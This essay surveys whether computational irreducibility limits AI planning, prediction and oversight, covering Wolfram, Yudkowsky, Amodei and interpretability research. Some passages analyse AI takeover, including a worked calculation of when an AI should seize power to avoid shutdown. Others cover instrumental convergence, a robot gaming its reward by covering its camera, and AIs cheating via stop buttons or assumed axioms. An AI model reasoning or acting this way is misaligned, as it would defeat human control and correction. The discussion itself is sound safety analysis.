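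Heninger accepts a limit on what AI can predict, but he still wants to slow AI development. He calculates that even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks the loss of the whole species would be worse than that figure implies.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a stronger conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AIs to surpass people at tasks such as writing software, hacking and designing bridges, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own. They expect more intelligence to help much less with long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country for ten years.

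In their view, the best possible forecast takes more skill the further ahead it reaches, but only up to a point. Beyond that, events are so unpredictable that a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model. An AI's superior ability therefore gives it the largest advantage in medium-term plans, and a shrinking advantage in plans that stretch over years.

Barak and Edelman also argue that people wouldn't face a scheming AI alone, because they would have AI engineers and advisers of their own. They compare this contest to one between a company with a human chief executive and AI staff, and a company run entirely by AIs. If long-term planning gains little from extra intelligence, the company run by AIs has no decisive advantage, and neither does an AI that plans to take over the world.

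Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much. Mayors scored lower still, at 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

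The Swedish figures support this only weakly. Lawyers and judges, whom Barak and Edelman count among the shorter-term professions, scored 0.9, almost the same as the heads of large companies. Among company heads, the scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. Barak and Edelman think that decisions involving more people have longer horizons, so by their theory the scores should fall with company size. AI Impacts adds that companies may be trading some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. It finds the idea of diminishing returns interesting but thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

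A more basic difficulty is that the scores compare people with other people, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range would gain. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation, remarking that an intelligence advantage can be little help in talking a dog out of a bone. But people who can't persuade the dog still decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies.

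Barak and Edelman attribute the limit on AI planning mainly to chaos, a word they use loosely for any large system in which many people react to one another. Part of this limit comes from missing data. For example, outsiders may be unable to predict a rival company's plans, but an AI that broke into the company's email could read them. An AI as good at hacking as Barak and Edelman expect could remove some of the uncertainty that is supposed to limit its planning.

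They also point to a problem in training. Developers often train an AI by letting it try a series of actions and rewarding it if the series succeeds. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 actions, so the AI receives little useful feedback. This is a shortage of training data, unrelated to chaos. Developers can ease it by rewarding the AI for progress along the way, or by letting it practise in simulations, where failures do little harm.

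Even if the argument succeeded, people would be safe only if the AIs helping them were reliable and available to everyone who needed them. Barak and Edelman accept that people could use short-term AIs to do great harm. They want researchers to use those AIs for defence, for instance to prove that important software is secure and to monitor other AIs. Their case is therefore that people could protect themselves if these defences were built.

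### Chaos, missing data and irreducible error

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates the possible limits more carefully in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay is about the good that AI could do. It asks how much extra intelligence would speed up progress in areas such as medicine, and lists five things that could hold progress back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow only so fast however clever the biologist
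- a lack of data
- intrinsic complexity
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei classes chaos as a form of intrinsic complexity. His example is the three-body problem, the task of predicting how three objects such as stars move under one another's gravity. He thinks that in general even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. He treats missing data as a separate limit. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few experimental results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

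The difference matters because people can collect missing data. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing instruments to measure what nobody could measure before. A lack of insight seems to have delayed gene editing with CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. He notes that researchers had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

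The limits Amodei describes aren't an argument that AI is safe. He lists human constraints partly because a well-behaved AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, but those constraints wouldn't restrain a hostile one. His later essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), starts from the same level of AI as the earlier essay. In a footnote to the earlier essay, he also suggested that diminishing returns would slow AIs down when they design better AIs. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of that essay, one commenter saw no argument that progress would stop around the level of the best humans.

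In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks involve a lot of *irreducible error*, which remains however good the forecaster is because the events themselves are partly random. They also think skilled people are already close to the limit this error sets.

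Irreducible error is the error that remains in even the best possible forecast from the available information, and it is different from computational irreducibility. Suppose that, given this information, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecaster will say 70%, and the candidate will lose in 30% of such cases. Faster computers won't change that, but better information might. If somebody learned that the candidate was about to withdraw, the forecast would change at once. So the limit can come from chaos or from missing data, and only the part from chaos would apply equally to an AI with far better access to information.

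Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already near the limit is a prediction, which contests between AIs and skilled people can test. It doesn't follow from chaos theory or any other.

### Wolfram's neural networks

Wolfram applies a similar argument to scientific research, but there the limit is the amount of computation required. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he argues that AI could never answer every scientific question, because it can't get around irreducibility any more than people can. He says it could still help by finding pockets of reducibility, and he trained several neural networks to see how well they did this.

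In his first and easiest test, Wolfram gave a small network part of a smooth, repeating curve, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and asked it to continue the curve. It reproduced the part it had seen but failed on the rest, and neither longer training nor a larger network solved the problem. Irreducibility can't explain this failure, because a simple formula describes the entire curve. The network failed to find that shortcut, though Wolfram says that a network trained on many such curves would surely succeed.

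For a harder test, Wolfram used a cellular automaton whose pattern mixes simple and complicated regions. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers to predict the bottom half of the pattern from the top half. The training set had 32 million examples, each starting from a row 64 cells wide. The network usually got the simple regions right but the complicated ones only vaguely right, and after a small mistake its predictions got steadily worse. More training helped for a while, and then the gains seemed to level off, although Wolfram noticed sudden improvements along the way and couldn't rule out more.

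Wolfram got similar results with the three-body problem. Given the starting positions and velocities, a network drew the simple orbits fairly well and did worse as the orbits became more complicated. Amodei uses the same problem as an example of chaos, but Wolfram attributes the difficulty mainly to the complexity of the orbits rather than to sensitivity to the starting state. His experiment doesn't really separate the two explanations. Chaos alone could make the task hard, because a network has to learn much finer distinctions when tiny differences at the start lead to very different orbits.

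Another test was to find a route instead of an outcome. The task was to turn the string A into BABA by repeatedly replacing any A with BBB or any BB with A. A network trained to write out the whole route made illegal moves. A second network only estimated how far each string was from BABA, and a program used those estimates to choose among the legal moves. This version reached BABA.

Every route between the two strings has the same length, although Wolfram says that its route was slightly longer than the shortest one. This follows from counting each B as 1 and each A as 3. Replacing A with BBB leaves the total unchanged, and replacing BB with A raises it by 1. The total must rise from 3 to 8, so every route uses the second replacement five times. These five moves create five new As, and since the route starts with one A and ends with two, the first replacement must remove four, which makes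 nine moves in all. Wolfram also says in his own technical note that all routes between two strings are equally long here. The count is a small pocket of reducibility. It gives the length of the route without any search, but doesn't show which moves to make.

These experiments are modest evidence about what AI can do. The networks were small, and a network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Wolfram calls the work a beginning and says that better AI might dramatically improve the results and conceivably change his overall conclusions. An AI that can write and run programs also doesn't need a shortcut for a small automaton, because it can simulate the rule and get the exact answer, using as much computation as anyone else would need.

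Wolfram's general argument is stronger than his experiments, but it limits people as much as AIs. It gives no reason to think that human scientists have found most of the useful pockets of reducibility, or that they would find the next ones before AIs do. In 2024 he expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontiers of mathematics. Mathematicians have since settled hundreds of old problems with AI. These results show that irreducibility left far more room for progress than he expected, though it may still put most mathematical questions out of reach.

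## Yudkowsky's reply and his 2024 conversation with Wolfram

A planner can win without predicting much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned for more than two decades that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He answers the argument from unpredictability by saying that people can expect to lose to a much smarter opponent even if they have no idea how it will beat them. In November 2024 he and Wolfram discussed AI for more than four hours and returned to irreducibility repeatedly.

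### Unpredictable moves and a predictable winner

Yudkowsky's usual example is chess. In his 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagines playing against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he could predict Kasparov's every move, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as good. He is too weak a player to predict the moves, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

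Yudkowsky later called this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who realised that authors can't work out exactly what a character much smarter than themselves would do. We become less sure of an opponent's actions as it gets smarter, but more sure of the result.

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which predicts a player's expected score from the difference in ratings. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The expected score is 0.76 with a 200-point advantage, 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800. A player would average 0.99 by, for example, winning 98 games out of 100 and drawing the other two.

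Predicting the moves is far harder. Even if the weaker player could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game would be 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a player strong. A program that picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Kasparov, but almost anyone can beat it. Kasparov chooses moves that lead toward a win, and if his opponent surprises him, he looks for another way to win. Many different games therefore end with him winning.

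We need to know two things to predict the winner of a game: what the player is trying to do, and that the player is better at it than the opponent. In chess we usually know both, but a spectator who suspected Kasparov of losing on purpose could not be confident of the result. Nobody has measured a superintelligence's skill in contests for control of the world, and nobody knows what it would be trying to achieve. Yudkowsky therefore needs separate arguments that a superintelligence would be far better than people at achieving its goals and that it would pursue goals people don't share.

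### Harder to check, no less dangerous

Chess also shows that a hard-to-predict world doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that when chess is extended to boards of any size, computing perfect play takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Even on the ordinary board, nobody can calculate most positions to the end, so both players approximate, and the one who approximates better usually wins. Similarly, an AI wouldn't need to predict the world perfectly to beat people, who can't do that either.

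Checking the player's moves in advance is difficult. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers knew exactly how it worked, but a person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to repeat a single three-minute search. In practice, the designers could learn Deep Blue's next move only by letting it search, though they could still expect it to play well.

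Suppose an AI's reasoning is irreducible and its developers want to know beforehand whether its plans will hurt anyone. They can't work out the plans with much less computation than the AI uses to make them. They could forbid a list of dangerous plans, but an AI smarter than they are may find one that isn't on the list. Yudkowsky calls such an AI *cognitively uncontainable*. He discussed the idea with the neuroscientist Sam Harris in an interview that MIRI published as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*.

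Irreducibility doesn't make the AI less able to reach its goal. It leaves the developers without a shortcut for predicting the AI's behavior, but the AI can use its own reasoning without predicting it. The prediction that Kasparov will win is a pocket of reducibility, because a spectator can make it without working out the moves.

The same reasoning can be reassuring. A patient can't predict every cut a surgeon will make, but can expect to benefit from the operation because the surgeon is skilled and wants the patient to recover. Similarly, if developers could establish that an AI had good goals, they wouldn't need to predict its plans. Wolfram's case against guarantees suggests this will be hard to establish, so irreducibility is more of a worry for Yudkowsky than a comfort.

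### Four hours on Machine Learning Street Talk

The AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the conversation on 11 November 2024 as a episode of 4 hours and 19 minutes, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. According to the podcast's description, it centred on Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI threatens human existence because alignment is hard and AIs may develop goals that conflict with human values. Wolfram acknowledged that there might be risks, but questioned whether AIs would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

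When MIRI (2025) announced the episode, it noted that Yudkowsky dislikes the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can calculate the path of AI development, but he claims similar confidence about where it will end.

The published contents list divides the episode into 29 parts. These six bear most directly on irreducibility and on whether a capable AI would be deadly:

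| Heading | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Computational Irreducibility and Intelligence Limitations | 0:06:46 | 13 min |
| AI Capabilities and Computational Constraints | 1:28:33 | 6 min |
| Computational Irreducibility and Probabilistic Prediction | 1:44:47 | 3 min |
| AI Safety and Predictability in Complex Systems | 2:29:52 | 21 min |
| Optimization Goals and Human Existential Risk | 3:02:18 | 7 min |
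| Dynamic AI Goals and Extinction Risk Debate | 3:34:00 | 22 min |

The first four parts take up about 44 minutes, or a sixth of the conversation. The headings identify the topics but not what either man said about them.

The two positions are easiest to reconcile on the point in the third heading. Even when people have no shortcut to an exact outcome, they may still be able to give good odds. For example, it is reasonable to give a distant cell in rule 30's centre column about a 50% chance of being black. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov is also probabilistic. Wolfram's argument that nobody can be certain what an AI will do is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that the result will very probably be bad.

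After the part on probabilistic prediction, the two men spent more than 20 minutes on "Teleological vs Mechanistic Explanations of AI Behavior". We can explain a chess program's move *teleologically*, by its goal, such as trapping the queen, or *mechanistically*, by the calculations that produced it. Yudkowsky predicts teleologically, which lets him skip the calculations that irreducibility makes so long.

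*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post on LessWrong, reports that Wolfram got bogged down early on in what "wanting" means and whether the word treats machines too much like people. The question matters to Yudkowsky's argument, though the listener found it tedious. "It wants to win" is a useful summary of a chess program because we can keep using it to predict what the program will do. If an AI's behaviour had no such summary, or the summary kept changing, Yudkowsky couldn't predict the result from the AI's goal and would have to work through its calculations instead.

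According to the LessWrong post, the two came closer to agreeing once Wolfram began to talk about steering towards goals instead of wanting. He imagined a space of all possible goals and asked how dangerous the goals in different regions would be if a capable system pursued them. He also suggested that small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm could lead to unwanted behaviour later, and concluded that an AI would probably end up with at least one subgoal that nobody had intended. The listener thought this was a real problem and close to Yudkowsky's own concern.

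The contents list has a later part on *mesa-optimisation*, the technical name for a similar problem. Training selects a system for scoring well on some measure, but the system may do so by pursuing a goal of its own that happened to score well in training. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to aim for a clean picture rather than a clean floor. The difference would show only once the robot discovered it could cover the camera.

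### Whether an arbitrary goal is lethal

Yudkowsky and Wolfram agreed that AIs may acquire unintended goals, but they disagreed about the consequences. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would be deadly unless it also cared about people. According to the listener, Wolfram didn't share this intuition. He compared the possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells. If all the shapes occur in nature, each ends up with some role in its environment, and he seemed to expect something similar of AIs with different goals.

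The comparison resembles Wolfram's ecosystem of AIs and has a similar weakness. Molluscs with odd shells coexist partly because none of them can do much to the others, but Yudkowsky is worried about a system that can remove whatever gets in its way.

His reason for expecting this is usually called *instrumental convergence*. Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. AIs with very different goals would therefore have reasons to seek the same kinds of power.

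The LessWrong post and its comments discuss this using one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that must copy a strawberry cell by cell. The listener expects AI to kill everyone if development continues as it is, but couldn't see why even a perfectly programmed AI would wreck the planet to copy a strawberry. One commenter answered that the task would need at least a few decades of technological advances, which a nuclear war might interrupt. The commenter argued that taking over the world would be the better plan if it gave the AI a better chance of success than leaving civilisation alone.

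The listener replied that it would be easier to disable the nuclear weapons. The commenter didn't think this would work for long, because people would repair the weapons or build new ones within months from stockpiled uranium. To rule out nuclear war for decades, the AI would have to guard the stockpiles by force or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good, and an AI that could do either could probably take over the world. The commenter showed that a harmless-sounding goal can give an AI a use for enormous power, but not that the AI would care enough about a small improvement in its odds to seize that power.

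A calculation with made-up numbers shows when an AI would benefit from seizing power. Suppose the AI cares only about finishing a project. If it leaves people in charge, it has a 95% chance of finishing. If it takes over first, the chance rises to 99%, but if it tries and fails, people shut it down and it never finishes. Let q be the chance that the takeover succeeds. Trying is worthwhile only if 0.99q is greater than 0.95, so q must be above about 96%. If people are likely to interfere, so that the AI has only a 50% chance of finishing under their control, q needs to be only about 51%.

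An AI with a 76% chance of taking over would try in the second case but not in the first, while an AI with a 99% chance would try in both. In chess, those chances correspond roughly to leads of 200 and 800 rating points. The same goal can therefore be safe in a moderately capable AI and dangerous in a much more capable one. Yudkowsky's claim about arbitrary goals is most convincing for an AI so far ahead of people that q is close to 1. Irreducibility also matters, because anything that makes a long plan unreliable lowers q.

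The calculation also assumes that the AI cares only about the project. If it placed even a little value on leaving people in control, it might give up a gain of four percentage points. The listener already agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but admitted to not knowing what would make nearly every useful AI pursue its goal so single-mindedly, which is the same step Wolfram was missing.

By the listener's account, Wolfram ended the conversation by telling Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, because the two men didn't share intuitions. This exasperated the listener, who thought Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to build up those intuitions. But Wolfram's request was reasonable, because Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how far ahead and how single-minded an AI would be, and intuition is a poor guide to either.

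### How listeners received it

The most common complaint on LessWrong was about digressions. The listener who wrote the post there spent the first hour "incredibly frustrated" because Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had written about at length in 2008. One commenter said that Wolfram hadn't done the reading and gave Yudkowsky no real opposition. Another recalled Yudkowsky complaining near the end that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first.

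The contents list supports the complaint, since its headings from about 23 to 81 minutes are mainly about consciousness, ethics, personal identity, truth and quantum mechanics. Some of these detours had little to do with whether AI will kill people. According to the listener, when Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram tended to ask what "bad" meant. But people don't need to define "bad" to agree that they don't want to die, and then to ask whether AI is likely to kill them.

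Wolfram also argued that our idea of space depends on how we perceive the world, and that an AI that thought a million times faster might have a completely different but equally valid physics. He added that the AI would still seem to us to obey our physics. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought this settled the matter because we can describe the AI's actions in our own terms and ask whether we would survive them.

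One commenter mainly blamed Wolfram, but thought that Yudkowsky also spent too long on contrived examples and seldom persuades people who don't already know his ideas. The commenter tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are irreducible, although Wolfram kept returning to the subject.

The commenter is largely right. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would be very good at getting what it wants and would want something incompatible with human survival. Neither premise is about shortcuts for predicting its behaviour. But irreducibility could weaken the first premise if it left little room for an AI to plan much better than people. It could also support the second, because developers who can't predict an AI's behaviour will find it harder to notice that its goals are wrong. So Wolfram was right to bring it up, though repeating that AIs are irreducible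 doesn't show which effect is larger.

The writer Bill Benzon was kinder in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), which he posted on his blog the day after the episode came out. He called the conversation long and rambling and found it hard to recommend as a whole, but he had expected the two to talk past each other much more. When they began to, he wrote, they worked hard to understand each other, and by the fourth hour they had managed to "find one another". He thought the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words.

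Benzon singles out the sixth and seventh sections of the episode, which are mostly about goals and run from just before the three-hour mark almost to the end. The LessWrong listener noticed an improvement earlier, in the second hour. Both accounts suggest that the conversation improved as it turned to what an AI would steer towards.

Benzon also reports Wolfram as saying that he has long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too. Like his comparison of AIs with the weather, this does little to answer Yudkowsky's argument, because the universe isn't trying to defeat anyone.

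### A forecast about Wolfram's views

One commenter on the LessWrong post was more impressed by Wolfram. The commenter had watched his face as he heard some of the arguments for the first time, and noted that near the end Wolfram said he couldn't process much of the discussion "in real time". The commenter expected him to think it over in the following weeks and perhaps fail to reassure himself. They gave a 20% chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose continuing ambitious frontier AI research, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. They thought he would most likely stay silent or remain curious and non-committal.

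On May 19, 2026, eighteen months after the episode's release, Wolfram answered a question about whether human oversight becomes more important as AI improves (*Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript*). He said that trouble starts when people expect an AI to get everything right. A driver who knows that a self-driving car makes mistakes at red lights will watch it there, but one who has only seen it drive perfectly will stop paying attention.

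He also discussed which decisions people should leave to AI. If a switch decides where $100 million goes, he said, it makes sense to pay someone $50,000 to work out which way to flip it rather than save that money by using an AI that costs a dollar. He was less sure that people would have a choice with autonomous weapons, because decisions may soon have to be made faster than a human can make them. He guessed that for now AIs seldom act directly on the world, and people more often follow an AI's suggestions out of laziness.

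These answers are advice about using AI carefully, and none of them includes a call to end frontier research. In *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram had been sceptical about labelling AI content, and called it a "hopeless task" even to define what should count as AI-generated.

His tone had changed little since before the conversation. When Mangu-Ward asked him in April 2024 whether people were too panicked about AI or not panicked enough, he replied that it "depends who 'we' is". He speaks in public often, so he could have called for a halt outside these few sessions. But the sessions fit the outcome the commenter thought most likely, and they count only slightly against the forecast, since something with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five.

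In one answer from May 2026, Wolfram came close to Yudkowsky's chess example. He said that AIs try to reach the result people asked for as quickly as possible, even by what looks to humans like cheating. If an AI could win a game by pressing the stop button at the right moment, he said, it would do that instead of playing. He had seen AIs produce surprisingly short mathematical proofs by adding an axiom that amounted to assuming the answer. As in the chess example, one could predict that the AI would reach its target without predicting how.

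Wolfram's remedy is experience. Someone with a feel for how hard a proof should be will notice when one is far too short and look more closely. This works as long as people can judge the AI's work, but it would help much less against a superintelligence whose plans they couldn't follow.

### Shapira, Berlinski and the tigers

Irreducibility came up again in a discussion the journalist Claire Berlinski hosted with Liron Shapira, who runs the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at 50%. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Shapira says his case follows *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that people keep tigers in zoos, and not the other way round, because the human brain is good at "outcome steering", or working backwards from a desired result to the actions that will achieve it.

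Shapira also uses chess as his example. A good player starts from the idea of a winning position and works out which piece to move now, and computers have done this better than people for decades. Outside chess there are far more possible moves, and chess programs are no help. Shapira thinks this is why people have kept their advantage in what he calls "the game of the universe", and he expects AI to overtake them soon.

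A participant then raised Wolfram's idea that the universe is computationally irreducible and that everything complex in it comes from very simple rules. Human intelligence would then be a product of simple computations, much like AI, and the participant wondered whether the two differ less than people assume. Berlinski asked what this had to do with the danger.

Shapira took it as an argument that the universe is too complex for an AI to control. He replied that if complexity prevented control, people couldn't have put tigers in zoos and couldn't hope to fly a rocket to Mars. Even if the universe is irreducible, he said, it is "highly engineerable" because it has enough stable, predictable features to work with. He sees no reason to think people have already found the best ways to use them.

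His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks irreducibility makes domination impossible, but it doesn't show how much further an AI could get than people have. Shapira also conflates irreducibility with chaos when he says that predicting the positions of three bodies in space a hundred years from now only takes a full simulation. This overlooks the problem of measuring where they start.

Shapira had answered an argument that the participant wasn't making. The participant agreed that the universe has pockets of reducibility, but thought the unstable processes underneath them would produce *fat tails*, meaning that extreme events happen more often than expected. They were asking what we might learn about AI from the evolution of human intelligence, and admitted they didn't know. Berlinski still couldn't see the relevance, and again asked whether anyone doubted that a superintelligence would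 disempower humanity. One participant did, saying there was too much uncertainty to be sure.

Another objection from the same discussion does more to weaken the comparison with tigers. One participant pointed out that a person alone and naked in a tiger's cage wouldn't last long. People gained power over tigers by cooperating and building up knowledge over thousands of years. They could also fail and try again, because a failed hunt might kill a hunter but didn't end the human species. Shapira fears that people will have no such chance to learn from mistakes with a superintelligence. But the AI might have the same problem, because a failed attempt to take over could lead people to shut it down before it could try again.

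## Can a trained network be predicted more cheaply than by running it?

Wolfram's case against guarantees applies only to AIs that do irreducible computation. If the systems that companies build don't, developers may be able to predict what a system will do from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, with less computation than running it takes.

### A single pass through the network

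Wolfram concedes that many networks aren't irreducible. In most neural networks, he writes in his 2023 essay, the input "ripples once through the system" and comes out as the output, whereas a Turing machine can return to the same piece of tape as often as necessary. Without such recirculation, he writes, a computation must be shallow and can't be irreducible. He thinks brains mostly compute shallowly too, and that people have to use computers for anything deeper.

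The concession fits Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, which compares how programs' running times grow with the number of steps. A network with 100 layers takes 100 steps for every input, so it has no growing computation to shorten.

The *transformer* is the type of network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems it can solve in one pass within a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems, using gates that may take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Such a circuit can multiply two long numbers, but most computer scientists believe it can't carry out a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Predicting Rule 110, for example, is P-complete, so a single-pass transformer probably can't do it for every starting row.

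### When a model reads its own reasoning

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and the network reads all the text so far before producing each one. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as *chain of thought*, the network can use its earlier results. Each pass through the network is still shallow, but there can be thousands of them. Wolfram suspected in 2023 that this would formally allow universal computation, through a very long text listing the successive states of a Turing machine's tape, but he thought that in practice ChatGPT did almost nothing but shallow computation. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so his remark about practice fits newer models less well.

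A transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens it can write. The tokens record the machine's state and what the machine has written on its tape. On each pass, the network looks up the relevant tokens and writes the next step.

With a limit, what the model can compute depends on how many steps it may take. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that the model gains little over a single pass if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, but can do much more if the number grows in proportion to the length. In experiments consistent with this, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems and found that they could represent the correct solution to the three inherently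 serial ones only by using intermediate steps.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved a result closer to irreducibility in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026). Let CoT(r(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in on the order of r(n) reasoning steps, where n is the length of the input. They showed that, for any reasonable r(n) that is at least n and any ε greater than 0, CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)) contains problems that CoT(r(n)) doesn't. For example, some problems that a transformer can solve in about n^1.1 steps can't be solved by any transformer in about n steps.

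Le and colleagues start their proof from a much coarser result. Turing machines and transformers can imitate each other with a limited loss of speed, so the time hierarchy theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems in r(n)^9 steps than in r(n). The proof then assumes, for contradiction, that transformers can solve no more problems in r(n)^(1+ε) steps than in r(n). Adding filler symbols to the input makes it longer, which allows the transformer more steps. Under the assumption, this padding shows that r(n)^(1+2ε) steps would not solve more problems either. Repeating the argument eventually reaches r(n)^9, which contradicts the first result.

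The theorem implies that for some tasks, no fast transformer can read a question and always correctly predict what a slow one will answer after long reasoning. But it doesn't show whether people ever give AIs those tasks. A model might write five pages about which of two restaurants to recommend and still be easy to predict, because one of them is closed. The theorem also concerns idealised transformers, which calculate with more digits as the text gets longer, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may be unable to learn what it could in principle compute.

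Wolfram's concession therefore doesn't apply to current reasoning models. They can do deep computation, but nobody has shown how much of what they do in practice is irreducible.

### Wolfram's miniature learning machines

In August 2024 Wolfram studied the question by building learning systems small enough to inspect in full. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* begins with an ordinary network of about 100 adjustable numbers, which he trained to reproduce a curve with sudden jumps. He then removed most of the connections, so that each unit received input from at most two others, and the network could still learn the curve.

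Wolfram next replaced the network with what he calls a *rule array*, a grid of black and white cells like a cellular automaton's, except that each position has its own rule, for instance rule 4 or rule 146. The choices of rule serve as the weights. To train the array, he changed one choice at random, ran the array, and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

This crude method worked surprisingly well. In one test, the goal was a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. Different runs reached the goal with different arrays, and most of them looked complicated, with no part that had an obvious function. Putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place also solves the problem, but random changes normally didn't find this simple solution. In another test, an array came close to reproducing the jumpy curve after 50,000 attempted changes.

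Wolfram also built some arrays by hand. To compute rule 30's result for three cells, he wrote the rule as a formula and laid out the array to follow it. This array was easy to read but considerably larger than the arrays produced by training, which were compact and looked random.

He concludes that machine learning searches the huge variety of things that simple programs do and picks out complicated behaviour that "happens to work", rather than building mechanisms. We can trace every step of a trained network, but we shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of how it gets its results. He thinks forcing networks to be understandable would probably take away most of their success.

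The study is good evidence that training often produces messy solutions rather than neat ones. It is weaker evidence of irreducibility, which Wolfram expects in these systems but doesn't prove. Data passes through a rule array once, as it does through the networks he had called too shallow to be irreducible. An array can also look tangled and still be easy to predict. Wolfram completely described what one small array does by running every possible starting row and counting the outcomes, although this doesn't explain why the array behaves that way.

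Wolfram also leaves what he calls an important loophole, which is that even an irreducible system has pockets of reducibility. He notes that the average error of large networks follows a smooth, regular curve during training, but he doubts whether such pockets will tell us anything we care about.

### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, is in effect a search for pockets of computational reducibility that people care about. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento".

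The researchers found a step in the model's computation that they could describe in words, and used it to change the answer predictably. This counts against the strongest reading of Wolfram's conclusion, that nothing inside a trained network corresponds to an idea people have. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many local successes like this are compatible with Wolfram's claim that there is no *general* account people can follow.

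The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, agrees with Wolfram that networks will often be too complex for people to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* nevertheless proposes explanations that only a computer needs to follow. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, but an algorithm would use it to calculate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic.

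In an example from ARC, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating each condition's frequency separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about 10^18. The smaller number is enough only because the conditions are known to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true risk would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

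### Estimating an average without running the network

The group's clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The paper estimates an MLP's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and take the mean.

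Their alternative is easiest to see with a single ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0. If the input follows the standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

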